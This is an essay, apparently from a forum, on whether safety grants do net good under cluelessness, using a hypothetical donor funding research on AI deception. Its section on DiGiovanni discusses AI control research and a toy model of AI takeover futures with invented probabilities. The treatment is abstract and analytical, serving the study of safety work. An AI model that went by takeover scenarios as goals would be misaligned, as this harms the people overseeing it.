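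For the donor, this is mainly a reason to lower d. Suppose there is an 80% chance that another funder would have paid for the same group. Her expected direct effect then falls from 10 to 2 in a billion, plus whatever the other funder does with the money she frees. But with the other funder's money, the group would also have trained the same people and improved the same company's reputation, so the milder side effects fall from −5 to −1 in a billion and d/S doesn't change.

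The ratio does change when only the intended effect or only the side effect is replaceable. For example, later researchers might have invented the same test for deception, in which case the grant just makes it available sooner. The trainee who left may spend years speeding up a company's research, though the company might have hired someone equally good. Tomasik also mentions an effect that favours early grants. He thinks the most important result of early safety work may have been to help the subject go mainstream. That counts as a side effect here, so the largest benefit of such work may not have been the one its funders were paying for.

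His cross-fertilisation argument is about people who move between causes. If 5% of the people we bring to cause W later move to cause X, then bringing someone to W is worth about 5% as much as bringing someone to X, even if W itself is useless. Competition for people can make the effect negative instead. If 5% of the donors to Homeopaths Without Borders would otherwise have given to Oxfam, then on this count alone, a dollar given to the homeopaths does about 5% as much harm as a dollar to Oxfam does good.

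Suppose the donor's grant brings 20 people into AI safety and one of them moves to capability work. The harm that person does cancels the good done by the other 19 only if it is 19 times as large as the good each of them does. If ten of the 20 leave, each needs to do only as much harm as each remaining person does good. Capability researchers may also move into safety work after reading the group's papers. To judge the net effect, the donor needs to know how many people move in each direction and how much harm one capability researcher does compared with the good one safety researcher does.

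### If the effects multiply

Tomasik's example adds a charity's effects together. A blogger whom he addresses as Ben argued in *Why Charities Might Differ in Effectiveness by Many Orders of Magnitude* (2014) that we should often multiply them. Cities grow by a different percentage each year, and this growth compounds, so luck alone eventually makes some cities thousands of times larger than others. Charities may work similarly, since good logistics improves everything else a charity does. Ben simulated charities with ten traits, each a random number from 0 to 10. The totals clustered around 50 when he added the traits, but the charities differed by many orders of magnitude when he multiplied them.

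*Charity Cost-Effectiveness Really Does Follow a Power Law*, a forum post, found that the cost-effectiveness of global health interventions was consistent with a power law, a distribution in which a few cases are vastly better than the rest. It also found that the data fit a log-normal distribution, which Ben's compounding produces. This is evidence that interventions differ greatly on their main measure, but it has no bearing on whether their side effects grow in proportion.

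Ben's formula assumes that they do. He writes total impact as I = DF, where D is the direct impact and F is a multiplier for everything that follows from it, and concludes that

E[I] = E[DF] = E[D] × E[F],

where E stands for the expected value. If one charity's expected D is 1,000 times another's and their expected multipliers are equal, its total impact is also 1,000 times larger, and Tomasik's shrinkage disappears.

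Ben attributes the second step to the linearity of expectations, but that rule covers sums. The average of a product equals the product of the averages only if D and F are uncorrelated, and for a safety grant they may well be correlated. Let F be the share of the direct benefit that remains after companies respond to the group's work. Suppose a modest success has D = 2 in a billion and companies ignore it, so F = 1. A major success has D = 18 in a billion, but it makes companies confident enough to release systems much sooner, so F = −0.2. If the two are equally likely, D averages 10 in a billion and F averages 0.4, so Ben's formula gives a benefit of 4 in a billion. The true expected value is the average of 2 × 1 and 18 × −0.2, which is −0.8 in a billion.

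Tomasik replied in the comments that although a charity's abilities may multiply together, its effects on the world mostly add up. Suppose the goodness of the world is peace times philosophical progress, P × Q, and a charity raises them by small amounts p and q. The gain is pQ + qP + pq. If p and q are each a millionth of the existing level, the last term is about a millionth of either of the others, so the gain is roughly the sum of the two separate effects. "No charity can double the amount of peace in the world," he wrote. Ben accepted that there might be several side effects to add up but thought each would still scale with the direct impact, as when twice as many bednets lead to twice as many extra years of schooling. Tomasik answered that international health charities don't differ 1,000-fold in the training they give or the publicity they attract.

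The donor's grant probably has side effects of both kinds. If a working test for deception makes AI products more reliable and companies richer, that effect grows with the test's success. But the trainees leave with their new skills even if the test never works, and the company's reputation may improve as soon as it announces the partnership. These effects depend on how much the group spends and whom it works with, so we have to add them separately.

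Where the multiplicative model applies, it preserves a project's large lead in the size of its effect, but that effect may be harmful. If the expected multiplier is negative, the project with the largest D does the most harm. *Counterproductive altruism* considers this possibility for charity in general. If extreme harms are as real a possibility as extreme successes, donors can't assume that the worst likely result of a failed project is wasted money.

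### Aiming at the risk

Another reply is that work aimed at a risk should change it more than work that affects it by accident. A commenter on the forum essay *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* imagined a donor who decides that bednets matter most for their effect on long-run economic growth. The commenter argued that this donor should stop buying bednets and look for the best way to raise growth. If bednets raise growth by accident, the donor should "do much better" by trying to raise it. It would be a suspicious coincidence if the best way to save children were also the best way to raise growth, just as it would be if an opera lover found that donating to the opera was also the best way to improve human welfare.

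This seems right as a comparison between causes. A group that studies deception in AI systems very likely affects the probability of an AI catastrophe more than a bednet charity does, and Tomasik's argument allows for a substantial gap. The reply also gives some reason to expect d to exceed any one side effect of the same grant, because the donor chose this group from many for its apparently large direct effect, not its side effects. But a donor who picks the project with the highest estimated d will tend to pick one whose d she has overestimated.

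But the side effects of a safety grant are much more closely tied to AI than those of bednets. The grant pays for skills that AI companies want and involves people those companies listen to. Someone who adjusts a nuclear reactor's controls to make it safer is far more likely than a passer-by to prevent a meltdown, but also to cause one. Targeting gives the donor more influence over the risk, but she still has to ask how much of that influence reduces it.

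Carl Shulman (2015), in *Comment on 'What is the expected effect of poverty alleviation efforts on existential risk?'*, considered cash transfers, which do a lot to reduce poverty but may have small, uncertain effects on animal welfare or existential risk. He suggested that a donor who worries about these effects can make a small extra donation to a charity that specialises in them, and so do better on every measure. This works because the specialist does more for its cause, per dollar, than the cash transfers could plausibly undo. A safety donor has no such specialist to turn to, because the harm she wants to offset is to the same cause her grant was meant to help. She could fund a second safety project, but she would need to know that its net effect was positive, which is what she was trying to find out about the first.

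DiGiovanni rejects the targeting reply more generally. In forum comments in 2026, he wrote that unintended effects plausibly dominate the cosmic-scale consequences of any action, even "capacity-building", where people gather money, knowledge or allies now so that they can act better later. The essay *Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me* quotes his explanation that such worries can look like nitpicking because we are "mistakenly privileging intended consequences". Its author replies that attempts to learn can go wrong, but learning helps people reach their goals in many areas of life, and sees no reason why altruism should be an exception. That is a fair reason to expect learning to have its intended effect. The donor can't yet say the same of safety grants, because nobody has a record of how often such grants have made a catastrophe less likely.

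## The case that nobody can say which effect is larger

A donor who holds the second position would start collecting such a record and expect her estimates of d and S to improve as it grew. DiGiovanni doubts that any record she could realistically collect would be enough. He thinks people overlook so many consequences of their actions, and picture the rest so roughly, that they can't say whether a safety grant does more good than harm overall. He calls this condition *unawareness*.

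In June 2026 DiGiovanni set out the argument as three premises:

1. To prefer one act to another out of impartial concern for everyone, we need grounds to expect that an idealized version of ourselves, who could add up all the possible consequences, would give it the higher expected value.
2. If our understanding of the two acts is coarse enough, we have no such grounds in either direction.
3. Our understanding of the total consequences of any two acts is in fact that coarse.

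If all three premises are true, impartial concern never gives us better reason to do one thing than another. The third bears most directly on the donor's figures, and DiGiovanni had defended it at length a year earlier.

### Rough descriptions and missing ones

DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, points out that nobody thinks about the future in terms of complete possible worlds. We use rough descriptions, such as "misaligned AI takes over" (misaligned means that the AI's goals conflict with ours), and each description covers a vast number of worlds, including some where the AI turns everything within reach into paperclips and some where it leaves humans 1% of the reachable universe.

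To put a value on the description, we need to know how likely each version is. DiGiovanni imagines one probability function that assigns 80% to the paperclips and 20% to the 1% share, and another that reverses those numbers. If the paperclip future is worth 0 and the other is worth 10, the takeover has an expected value of 2 on the first function and 8 on the second. He sees no good reason to settle on either function or on a compromise between them, so he keeps both. Philosophers call beliefs of this kind *imprecise credences*, and call the set of probability functions a *representor*. An act then has one expected value for each function in the set. DiGiovanni says one act is better than another only if it has the higher expected value on every function. If it has the higher value on some functions and the lower value on others, the two acts are incomparable.

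Possibilities that nobody has thought of go into one last hypothesis, the *catch-all*. We can only guess at its contents from the considerations we have already found, and DiGiovanni thinks we find them in a biased way. In his example, people campaigning for the welfare of AI systems that may be conscious realize that public sympathy for AIs could help a misaligned AI take over. They should probably become a little more pessimistic about the effects they still haven't thought of, but they can't know how much more, because that depends on how likely they were to stumble on this particular worry, given what else is out there. People may notice reasons for acting because they like to act, or dangers because they are cautious. Everyone is also influenced by their own interests, the conversations they happen to have, and what the founders of their movement cared about.

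In a comment on DiGiovanni's 2026 summary, Robi Rahman said this sounded like good news, because if a discovery shows which way our estimates are biased, we can correct them and act on the result. DiGiovanni answered that the discoveries point in several directions and that the right overall correction is unclear. For the same reason, he won't assume that the unknown effects cancel out.

DiGiovanni thinks we have far too little time and knowledge to sort all possible futures into categories fine enough to show whether those in which the campaign helps matter more than those in which it does harm. One could, for example, separate futures in which it is hard to tell whether an AI is conscious from those in which it is easy. Ten yes-or-no features like this already make 1,024 categories, and each would still contain futures of both kinds.

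### What a safety programme has to get right

DiGiovanni, borrowing from Anni Leskelä, argues that an intervention has to meet two requirements. *Outcome robustness* requires that the intended result would be good on balance. *Implementation robustness* requires that the intervention actually moves things toward that result without doing greater harm elsewhere. He doubts that safety work meets either requirement. He is unsure, for instance, whether a universe settled by humans would be better than one settled by misaligned AIs. But people who grant that averting an AI catastrophe would be very good have largely accepted outcome robustness, so for them the difficulty is implementation robustness.

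His case study is AI control, research on preventing AI systems from doing serious harm even if they try to. A control programme could fail at implementation by making an AI takeover more likely. Companies that adopt its methods might grow complacent, the research might speed up AI development, or the people it attracts might have reduced the risk more by doing something else. The programme could also make a takeover less likely but raise another, equally grave risk, such as a war between great powers fought with new weapons of mass destruction.

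To show how much depends on this, DiGiovanni builds a small model with four possible long-term futures:

- *Rogue*: AIs that have disempowered humans impose their values and settle space.
- *Benevolent*: relatively benevolent humans do so.
- *Malevolent*: relatively malevolent humans do so.
- *Other*: anything else happens.

The programme changes the probability of each future. The four changes add up to zero, since any probability that one future loses goes to the others. To find the programme's net value, we multiply each change by the value of that future and add the results. The table shows this calculation for four of DiGiovanni's cases.

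| What the programme does | Rogue | Benevolent | Malevolent | Other | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers takeover risk by 0.5 points | −0.005 × 0 = 0 | 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.006 | 0.005 × −0.1 = −0.0005 | −0.01 × 0.5 = −0.005 | +0.0005 |
| Raises takeover risk by 0.5 points | 0.005 × 0 = 0 | 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.006 | 0.005 × −0.1 = −0.0005 | −0.02 × 0.5 = −0.01 | −0.0045 |
| Lowers takeover risk by 0.2 points, all of it going to Benevolent | −0.002 × 0.1 = −0.0002 | 0.002 × 0.6 = 0.0012 | 0 | 0 | +0.0010 |
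| Lowers takeover risk by 0.2 points, four-fifths of it going to Other | −0.002 × 0.1 = −0.0002 | 0.0004 × 0.6 = 0.00024 | 0 | 0.0016 × −0.2 = −0.00032 | −0.0003 |

DiGiovanni says he pulled the numbers "out of thin air", and that this is the point, because he thinks nobody has better ones. The shifts are far larger than a single grant could produce, but dividing them all by the same number scales down the net value by the same factor without changing its sign. If we divide by 500,000, the half-point change in takeover risk becomes 10 in a billion, our donor's figure for d, and the net values in the top two rows become +1 and −9 in a billion.

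The top two rows make backfire look somewhat more damaging than it is. If we keep the other figures and let Other absorb the difference, the net value is −0.002 even when the programme leaves takeover risk unchanged, mainly because the programme also makes a malevolent future half a point more likely. So nearly half of the −0.0045 does not come from a higher takeover risk. The net value reaches zero when the programme lowers takeover risk by 0.4 points.

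The bottom two rows depend on Other (−0.2) being worse than a takeover (0.1). With these values, the programme does good if more than 37.5% of the probability it takes from Rogue goes to Benevolent. If Other were at least as good as a takeover, the programme could not be harmful, however that probability was divided. A donor can ignore this kind of failure if they think nothing else the grant makes more likely would be as bad as a takeover, but a donor who fears a war that kills everyone has to take it seriously.

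All these figures come from ranges that DiGiovanni considers reasonable. For example, he thinks the programme could lower takeover risk by up to two percentage points or raise it by up to one. If we take the middle of every range, the net value is about +0.0019, so someone willing to average would support the programme. DiGiovanni thinks averaging misrepresents what we know, because nothing in our evidence favors the middle.

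Greaves and MacAskill doubt that any reasonable representor would include very pessimistic figures for AI safety. DiGiovanni thinks they badly understate how easily such work can backfire. A rule for what belongs in the representor would help. In *AMA*, a question session that Toby Tremlett hosted on the forum in July 2026, a participant asked DiGiovanni whether to include a probability function whenever the evidence fails to exclude it, or only when there is some positive reason to take it seriously. He said neither was quite right. He suggested setting probabilities much as people who use precise ones do, and including all the candidates whenever the choice between them seems arbitrary. Greaves and MacAskill could follow that advice in good faith and still exclude the functions on which safety work is harmful, because that choice doesn't seem arbitrary to them.

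The model therefore clearly illustrates the third premise but is only weak evidence for it. The harms in the model also have causes that people have already named, such as complacent companies and arms races. Someone in the second position can reasonably ask whether studying those causes would narrow the range from minus two points to plus one.

DiGiovanni describes another way a project can lose its positive value on some probability functions. Suppose the donor's grant would be worth +5 on every function if it affected nobody else's plans. But it also leads a researcher called Bob to abandon a project whose value ranges from −20 to +20, depending on the function. On the function that most favors Bob's project, the grant is now worth 5 − 20 = −15. The donor would have to evaluate Bob's project as well as her own, and the less she knows about what the people she recruits would otherwise have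 done, the harder it is for her grant to have positive value on every function.

### Friederich on backfire

DiGiovanni published his essays on a forum, but academic philosophers have defended parts of his case. Friederich (2025) comes closest to his worry about implementation, arguing in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term* that serious attempts to shape the long-term future are prone to backfire for systematic reasons.

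Friederich starts by distinguishing two kinds of causal connection. An *insensitive* connection holds under many different background conditions, as when flipping a switch turns on a lamp whatever the weather and whoever is in the room. A *sensitive* connection holds only if countless other things happen just as they did, as in Greaves's example of helping an old lady across the road, which leads to the birth of a particular child. Friederich thinks we can ignore sensitive effects, since any number of other events could equally be called their cause. He thinks we can't ignore several opposing insensitive effects, and that complex cluelessness usually comes from these.

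We can observe the side effects of giving away bednets. GiveWell examined whether the giveaways make mosquitoes more resistant to insecticide, disrupt local markets for nets, lead to unequal treatment within communities or draw skilled workers away from more urgent jobs. It concluded that none of these was likely to outweigh the benefit. We have no comparable record for work on existential risk, meaning risks to humanity's survival or long-term prospects.

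Friederich's main example is research on solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. The research is meant to produce a workable plan and then lower temperatures. But once politicians see geoengineering as a real option, they may try less hard to cut emissions, and the planet may end up warmer. Even a small trial could weaken their resolve, so it is hard to test for this effect without causing it. Friederich adds that cutting nuclear stockpiles can make a first strike more tempting, and that research on enhanced pathogens can cause the outbreak it was meant to prevent. In AI, people who race to the frontier to keep ahead of less careful rivals may bring about advanced AI before anyone knows how to align it. He calls such conflicting effects "the rule, not the exception" in work on existential risk, and says it is surprisingly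 hard to think of projects without them.

These examples show that such work can backfire in ways its supporters would take seriously. They don't show how often it does, because Friederich picked them to make his point. His AI example also concerns companies that build frontier systems, and it applies less obviously to a small group that studies deception. His conclusion is also more modest than DiGiovanni's. If we live at a time when the risks are unusually high and we can lower them permanently, he thinks there are "plausibly excellent options" for doing so. He rejects the suggestion, which Greaves made in her 2020 talk, that donors can escape complex cluelessness by aiming at the far future. On his account, a donor who switches from bednets to AI safety for that reason is moving to an area where the side effects are harder to check.

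### Mogensen and the boy dressed as Batman

Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, doesn't think bednets escape the problem so easily. He compares the Against Malaria Foundation with Make-A-Wish, a charity that grants wishes to seriously ill children. An average wish costs about $7,500. On GiveWell's figures at the time, the malaria charity could do roughly as much good with that money as saving two to ten young children.

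Mogensen argues that somebody who wants only to do the most good need not prefer the malaria charity to Make-A-Wish. Like Greaves, he points out that bednets affect population size, which could change humanity's chances of survival by enough to outweigh the lives saved. He thinks the evidence is so ambiguous that a reasonable representor would include at least one probability function that favors Make-A-Wish. If all the functions must agree before we prefer one charity, we have no grounds for preferring either.

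He expects the same problem with efforts to prevent extinction, including efforts to spread awareness of the dangers of AI. We have no good evidence that these efforts achieve their ultimate aims, and we won't get any, because the results lie too far in the future for us to observe. That leaves us with intuitive guesses, which have a poor record in areas where we can test them.

DiGiovanni's argument keeps this structure and adds that we should expect the probability functions to disagree because the possibilities themselves are too vague to value. Mogensen, by contrast, admits that he can't prove a rational person's beliefs must be so spread out and that he relies largely on intuition. He is inclined to believe the usual rankings of charities are correct, but he knows of no plausible theory of choice that supports them without playing down how little we know.

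### How often have verdicts been reversed?

DiGiovanni also bases his third premise on history. People trying to improve the world have repeatedly discovered considerations that reversed their conclusions, and he infers that more remain undiscovered. In the July question session, Ben West asked him for the clearest example, ideally one in which a single consideration led people from confidently believing one thing to confidently believing the opposite.

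DiGiovanni suggested the campaign to persuade people to eat less beef as an example of a reversal. It looks good for animals until you consider that people may switch to smaller animals, many more of which must be raised and killed for the same amount of meat. He thought a clear reversal was harder to find in work on the far future, because most people in that field were never very confident. But he said a reversal could count as evidence even if people were uncertain both before and after it.

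West wasn't persuaded. One of DiGiovanni's examples is early publicity about the dangers of AI, which may have helped start the companies that now build it. West pointed out that Bostrom had named this type of danger, an "attention hazard", in 2011. He also remembered someone telling him at a 2015 conference that MIRI, an early AI safety organization, was doing more harm than good for that reason. People had thought of the risk but misjudged its size. He added that the considerations people discuss at such conferences now are mostly more precise versions of those they discussed in 2016.

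DiGiovanni replied that people had been only roughly aware of the risk and hadn't pictured the specific chain of events, which may be why they gave the risk too little weight. Another participant thought a decade was too short a test and gave the example of gunpowder. The people who discovered it were looking for eternal life and could hardly have assigned a sensible probability to modern warfare.

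West's evidence is one person's memory of one movement, but his distinction matters to the donor. If earlier funders misjudged a risk they knew about, she can learn from their mistake and give more weight to the trainees who leave and the companies that grow complacent, as the second position recommends. If nobody had imagined the risk, a better estimate of the known risks won't protect her. The founding of the AI companies looks to me more like a misjudged risk, but the gunpowder example is a good reason to be cautious about applying that lesson to the next thousand years.

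A participant in the same session asked whether a good theory of past "movements trying to shape transformative technologies" would settle matters. DiGiovanni suspected that it wouldn't. He accepts that enough information and good enough models could in principle end our cluelessness, and that very advanced AI might provide them. But he sees no reason to think that skill at forecasting the next few years carries over to forecasting the total consequences of an act. Lewis, a critic he quotes in his 2026 summary, thinks that it carries over somewhat, and that being slightly better than chance is enough to rank acts. DiGiovanni answers that we have never been able to check our intuitions about total consequences, and that they may reflect our biases.

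The donor accepts that averting a takeover would be very good, so she mostly needs to know whether her grant makes one less likely. Since a takeover could happen within years or decades, forecasting skill helps more with that question than with estimating the total value of everything that follows, though AI has no close precedent to forecast from.

### The August 2026 essays

The competition for critiques produced some ingenious replies. DiGiovanni's two fellow judges also had ties to the argument. He credits Jesse Clifton with key points in it, and Andreas Mogensen wrote its academic forerunner. The judges' comments, which Aldred and Tremlett published with the results, are still the most detailed assessment of the entries.

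Elliott Thornley won first prize for arguing that imprecise credences can still give some guidance. Suppose the donor has two probability functions and three uses for her money. Funding the deception group has an expected value of 10 on the first function and 0 on the second. Funding a campaign to pause AI has an expected value of 0 on the first and 10 on the second, and funding a conference for both camps has an expected value of 4 on each. No two of these options are comparable under DiGiovanni's rule. But if she tosses a coin to choose between the group and the campaign, her expected value is 5 on both functions, which is higher than the conference's on both. She therefore has good reason to prefer the coin toss to the conference, so at least some preferences are justified.

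Clifton called this "a really neat argument", but he doubted that it lends much support to the options that remain. He pointed out that staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be best under one probability function and terrible under another, under which we should leave and push for a pause. In the example, Thornley's method rules out the conference but doesn't help us choose between funding the group and funding the campaign, which was the harder question.

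Magnus Vinding, who shared second prize, objected that under DiGiovanni's rule one function that ranks two acts differently from the rest can turn a clear preference into no preference. He proposed degrees of preference. One of his formulas divides the distance between the midpoints of two acts' expected-value ranges by the sum of the ranges' half-widths. If the grant's expected value runs from −2 to 10 and keeping the money is worth exactly 0, the midpoint is 4, the half-width is 6, and the donor should favor the grant to degree 4/6, or about 0.67. Clifton worried mainly that the edges of a representor are hopelessly fuzzy. If the bottom of the range is really −12, the midpoint becomes −1 and the formula slightly favors keeping the money. The formula makes the donor's choice depend on the worst plausible case, which she knows less well than almost anything else about her grant.

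Another shortlisted entry, *A case for ignoring unawareness* (Crisford, 2026), considers the most practical reply, which is that we lose nothing by assuming the argument is wrong, since we would have no good reason to choose one act over another if it were right. Crisford grants that DiGiovanni answers this convincingly by pointing out that impartial concern isn't our only reason for acting. We can also care about honesty and compassion, and if impartial concern doesn't favor any act, we should decide by those. A donor who ignores unawareness could therefore miss a better use for the $1 million, which she might have found by asking what else she cares about.

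### Acts that seem obviously good

Many critics find the conclusion unbelievable whatever the premises. A reader asked DiGiovanni whether everyone is always clueless from the impartial point of view, and he said that we are probably clueless at present about how any two acts compare. The argument would then apply to rescuing a drowning child as well as to funding AI safety, and most of us are more confident that rescuing the child is good than we are of any of the three premises.

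DiGiovanni replies, as he did about killing the hundred researchers, that we have other reasons to do the right thing. He also denies that we can see that an act has better total consequences the way we might see that one tower is taller than another. That judgment is only as reliable as our understanding of the consequences, which here extend across the whole future.

One of the competition's judges saw that this doesn't fully solve the problem. In the discussion under *Announcing Cluelessness Critiques Competition* (Tremlett, 2026), a commenter quoted the judge as saying that any plausible moral view must imply that we should save two drowning children rather than one, if all else is equal. Compassion seems to support either rescue, so choosing between them requires counting the children saved, and that number is a consequence. If consequences matter here, DiGiovanni's allies have to explain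 why these ones count when the rest of the future doesn't. I think this is the best reason to suspect that one of the premises is false, though it doesn't show which one.

Richard Ngo objects that we make sensible everyday decisions even though we never have exact models and always overlook things, and he asks why decisions about the impartial good should be different. DiGiovanni answers that unawareness comes in degrees, and becomes a problem when the comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. He thinks ordinary decisions don't have this problem and cosmic ones have it badly. A safety grant seems to fall in between. Its effect on one company's release decision next year is an ordinary matter, its effect on the probability of a takeover is much less so, and its effect on the next million years is the kind of cosmic question he had in mind.

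The donor can't simply conclude that the argument must be wrong somewhere and go ahead with the grant. DiGiovanni points out that what she should do depends on which premise fails. If we may set aside the consequences we are clueless about, the first premise is false, and she should arguably turn to causes with near-term benefits. If we should always act on our best guess about the total, the second premise is false, and she has to include every consideration she can think of, however strange. That guess would have to cover the trainees, the company's reputation and Bob's abandoned project, along with the catastrophe she hopes to prevent.

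## The case for choosing without weighing every effect

In *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, Gregory Lewis says he thinks the donor can make that guess and should act on it. He agrees that putting a number on every remote effect and moving on is too glib, but he thinks the remedy is to work out which numbers would change with more thought, and then do some of that thinking. People who favor *bracketing* would instead let her leave out the consequences she can't weigh and choose by the rest.

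### Fragile and resilient guesses

Lewis calls a degree of belief *resilient* if further inquiry is unlikely to move it, and *fragile* if inquiry probably would. Someone who has tossed a coin ten thousand times may be 50% confident that it will land heads next time, and also 50% confident that a bill will pass in a parliament she has never read about. An hour's research could easily change her confidence about the bill but would hardly change it about the coin.

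Lewis uses this to redraw Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cluelessness. Waving an arm might start or prevent a hurricane, but we know that no amount of study would tell us which. Our uncertainty is resilient, so we can treat the effect as neutral and ignore it. It is also very hard to say whether economic growth in poor countries is good for the distant future, but Lewis expects that his central estimate would move if he spent an hour, a week or a decade on the question. He thinks people should study such questions according to their scale (how much of an act's value depends on the answer) and tractability (how much an hour's work improves the guess). He thinks effective altruists have probably erred by refining estimates of near-term benefits while making only naive guesses about these larger questions.

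We can try this on the donor's invented figures, all in billionths. The direct effect is 10, the company's gain in reputation is −3, and the newcomers' effect is +2. Suppose she thinks the trainees' effect is equally likely to be −4 or −10. Her best guess is then −7, which makes the total 2, so she makes the grant. If she could learn the true figure first, she would make the grant at −4, when the total is 5, and keep the money at −10, when the total is −1. That policy averages 2.5, so learning the figure would add at most 0.5, a quarter of the grant's expected value.

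Now suppose the company's gain in reputation might contribute either −1 or −5. With the trainees at −7, the total would be 4 or 0. She has no reason to withhold the grant in either case, so it isn't yet worth paying to find out which figure is right. It would become worthwhile if she learned that the trainees' effect was −10, because the total would then be 1 or −3.

The trainees are also easier to study. A funder can find out where former grantees work five years later and ask what they would have done without the money, but no record shows how careful a company would have been without its safety partners. So the trainees deserve her attention first among the side effects she knows about. The direct effect may deserve even more attention. If d is equally likely to be 2 or 18, the total is −6 or 10, and finding out which value is correct is worth 3, six times as much as learning about the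 trainees. But she could not find that out by surveying former grantees.

### Do rough guesses beat chance?

Lewis uses his forecasting record as evidence that such guesses are worth acting on. In December 2017 a forecasting site asked whether another EU member state would schedule a referendum on leaving the EU or the euro before 2019. Lewis knew almost nothing about politics in the 27 countries and quickly answered 10%. None did, which gave him a Brier score of 0.02. This score adds the squared errors on "yes" and "no", so lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.5. Lewis averaged about 0.23 across all his questions, compared with about 0.32 for the median forecaster on the same questions.

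A person with imprecise credences might have refused to rule out a probability above 50% for a referendum, and so could not have said that betting against it at even odds was better than not betting. Lewis thinks this means passing up easy money.

Forecasters can often start from the frequency of similar past events, but nobody has that figure for the long-run effects of safety grants. Lewis replies that forecasters, too, often have to go well beyond their data. In 2019 they had to judge whether Mick Mulvaney would last the year as White House chief of staff. They could look up staff turnover, but they also had to decide whether a rumor that his job was at risk should raise a 10% estimate to 11% or to 67%.

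The dispute is partly about how long people must think before their guesses become useful. Lewis quotes Phil Trammell, who suggests that a truly clueless person's guesses do no better than chance for some initial period of thought, which might last thousandths of a second or thousands of years. Lewis takes the forecasting record as evidence that this period is short. That seems reasonable for the trainees' careers, which resemble things forecasters already predict. The record is weaker evidence that people can usefully guess whether a technique for detecting deception would prevent a takeover, because nobody has scored predictions of that kind.

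DiGiovanni objects instead that precise numbers are arbitrary, which is a separate problem from their being uncomfortable or difficult to choose. The donor's example shows how this could matter. Her best guess about the trainees was −7, the average of −4 and −10. If she had used −16 as the bad case instead of −10, the average would have been −10 and she would have kept the money. She has no evidence that favors one bad case over the other. DiGiovanni also thinks that saying precise numbers lead to better decisions begs the question, because a forecaster's record supports this only if it carries over to the new problem, which he doubts.

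Lewis answers that we usually have some sense of which numbers are more plausible. Someone who can imagine either a 5% or a 70% chance of rain tomorrow may still find one figure more reasonable. He thinks she should use these impressions, however vague, to weight the possibilities. Like Vinding, he objects to letting a single probability function block a comparison when all the others agree, which he calls "radically anti-majoritarian".

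He also worries that imprecise beliefs can stop people learning. Someone's representor for a coin of unknown bias might contain every possible opinion about it, including some that a thousand heads in a row would barely change. The range of probabilities would then stay as wide as before, however often the coin landed heads. The donor could have the same problem if she surveyed 500 former trainees, since her representor might include a probability function on which such surveys are nearly worthless. She could exclude that function because it would prevent her from learning, but Lewis thinks that looks ad hoc.

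Lewis would, however, be roughly indifferent about the question, as he is about the hurricane, if investigation revealed an endless series of considerations, each reversing the conclusion drawn from the last. DiGiovanni thinks we already have good reason to expect something like this.

### How bracketing works

DiGiovanni also helped work out a way to choose without a best guess, in *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025). The paper starts from the common intuition that we should give to the malaria charity and not to Make-A-Wish, even if we have no idea which is better in the very long run. It turns that intuition into a rule about *beneficiaries*, which may be people or regions of space and time.

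For any group of beneficiaries, act B is better than act A if the group's expected total welfare is at least as high under B on every probability function in the representor, and higher on at least one. The acts are equally good for the group if the totals are the same on every function. Otherwise the comparison is indeterminate, and we are clueless about that group. The paper gives two ways to proceed:

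- *Bottom-up bracketing* takes the beneficiaries one at a time and drops everyone for whom the comparison is indeterminate. It then ranks the acts by what is better for those who remain, taken together.
- *Top-down bracketing* looks at groups. A *bracket-set* is any non-empty group for which the comparison is determinate, and it is *maximal* if no larger bracket-set contains it. B ranks above A if and only if B is at least as good as A for every maximal bracket-set and better for at least one.

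The table adapts the paper's example. Future generations get −100 if the world's resources run out and 50 if they don't. The chance that they run out is 30% if we fund a wish, and anywhere from 20% to 80% if we fund bednets.

| Beneficiary | Bednets | Wish |
|---|---|---|
| Child at risk of malaria | 10 | 0 |
| Sick child hoping for a wish | 0 | 1 |
| Future generations | −70 to 20 | 5 |
| Everyone | −60 to 30 | 6 |

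The comparison between bednets and the wish is indeterminate for everyone together and for future generations alone. The two children form the only maximal bracket-set. Bednets are worth 10 to them and the wish is worth 1, so both methods choose bednets.

In the paper, the range for bednets starts at 30%. With that range, bednets could never be better for future generations than the wish. The comparison for future generations is therefore determinate after all, and neither method recommends bednets. Lowering the bottom of the range to 20% fixes the example without affecting the theory.

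Kollin and colleagues prefer the top-down method because of cases like this one. Act A gives Ann 1 for certain and gives 10 to either Bea or Cal, depending on an event whose probability we don't know at all. Act B gives Ann nothing and gives 20 to whichever of Bea and Cal would get nothing under A. Whatever happens, the total is 11 under A and 20 under B. But either act might be better for Bea, and either might be better for Cal, so the bottom-up method leaves them both out and recommends A because it is better for Ann. The top-down method considers all three together and recommends B.

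### Bracketing a safety grant

The donor can't use this rule to keep the direct effect, which she can describe, and bracket the side effects she can't weigh. The rule sets aside beneficiaries, and both kinds of effect change the same people's chance of dying in the same catastrophe. For each person alive today, the grant lowers that chance by d + S, where d is the direct effect and S is the sum of the side effects.

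Suppose she can say only that d + S lies between −1 and 5 in a billion, and that she is comparing the grant with $1 million of bednets, which would save about 250 children. The bottom-up method leaves out almost everyone alive, because the grant might make them slightly safer or slightly less safe. Those it keeps include the researchers, whose salaries matter more to them than a billionth of a chance of death, and the 250 children, whose lives outweigh those salaries, so the method favors bednets. The top-down method can include all eight billion people, to whom the grant is worth between −8 and 40 lives. It therefore also favors bednets, provided that their indirect effects on people alive today are small.

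If d + S is positive on every function, the grant still reduces the risk to people alive now, but the size of the reduction matters too. With Greaves and MacAskill's cautious 0.1% risk of catastrophe, the direct effect alone is worth 80 present lives, fewer than the 250 that bednets would save. But if the risk is 10% and $1 billion would still remove 1% of it, the donor's million is worth 8,000 present lives. If at least a tenth of that remained after side effects on every function, bracketing would favor the grant over bednets without counting anyone in the future. This assumes the catastrophe would come soon enough to kill people alive today.

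The grant is harder to justify by its effects on future generations than by its effects on people alive now. Even if it were certain to lower the risk of an AI takeover, it might also harm future generations in another way, and under some probability functions that harm might outweigh the benefit, as in DiGiovanni's model. We would then set aside the effects on future generations, while the effects on people alive now might still favor the grant.

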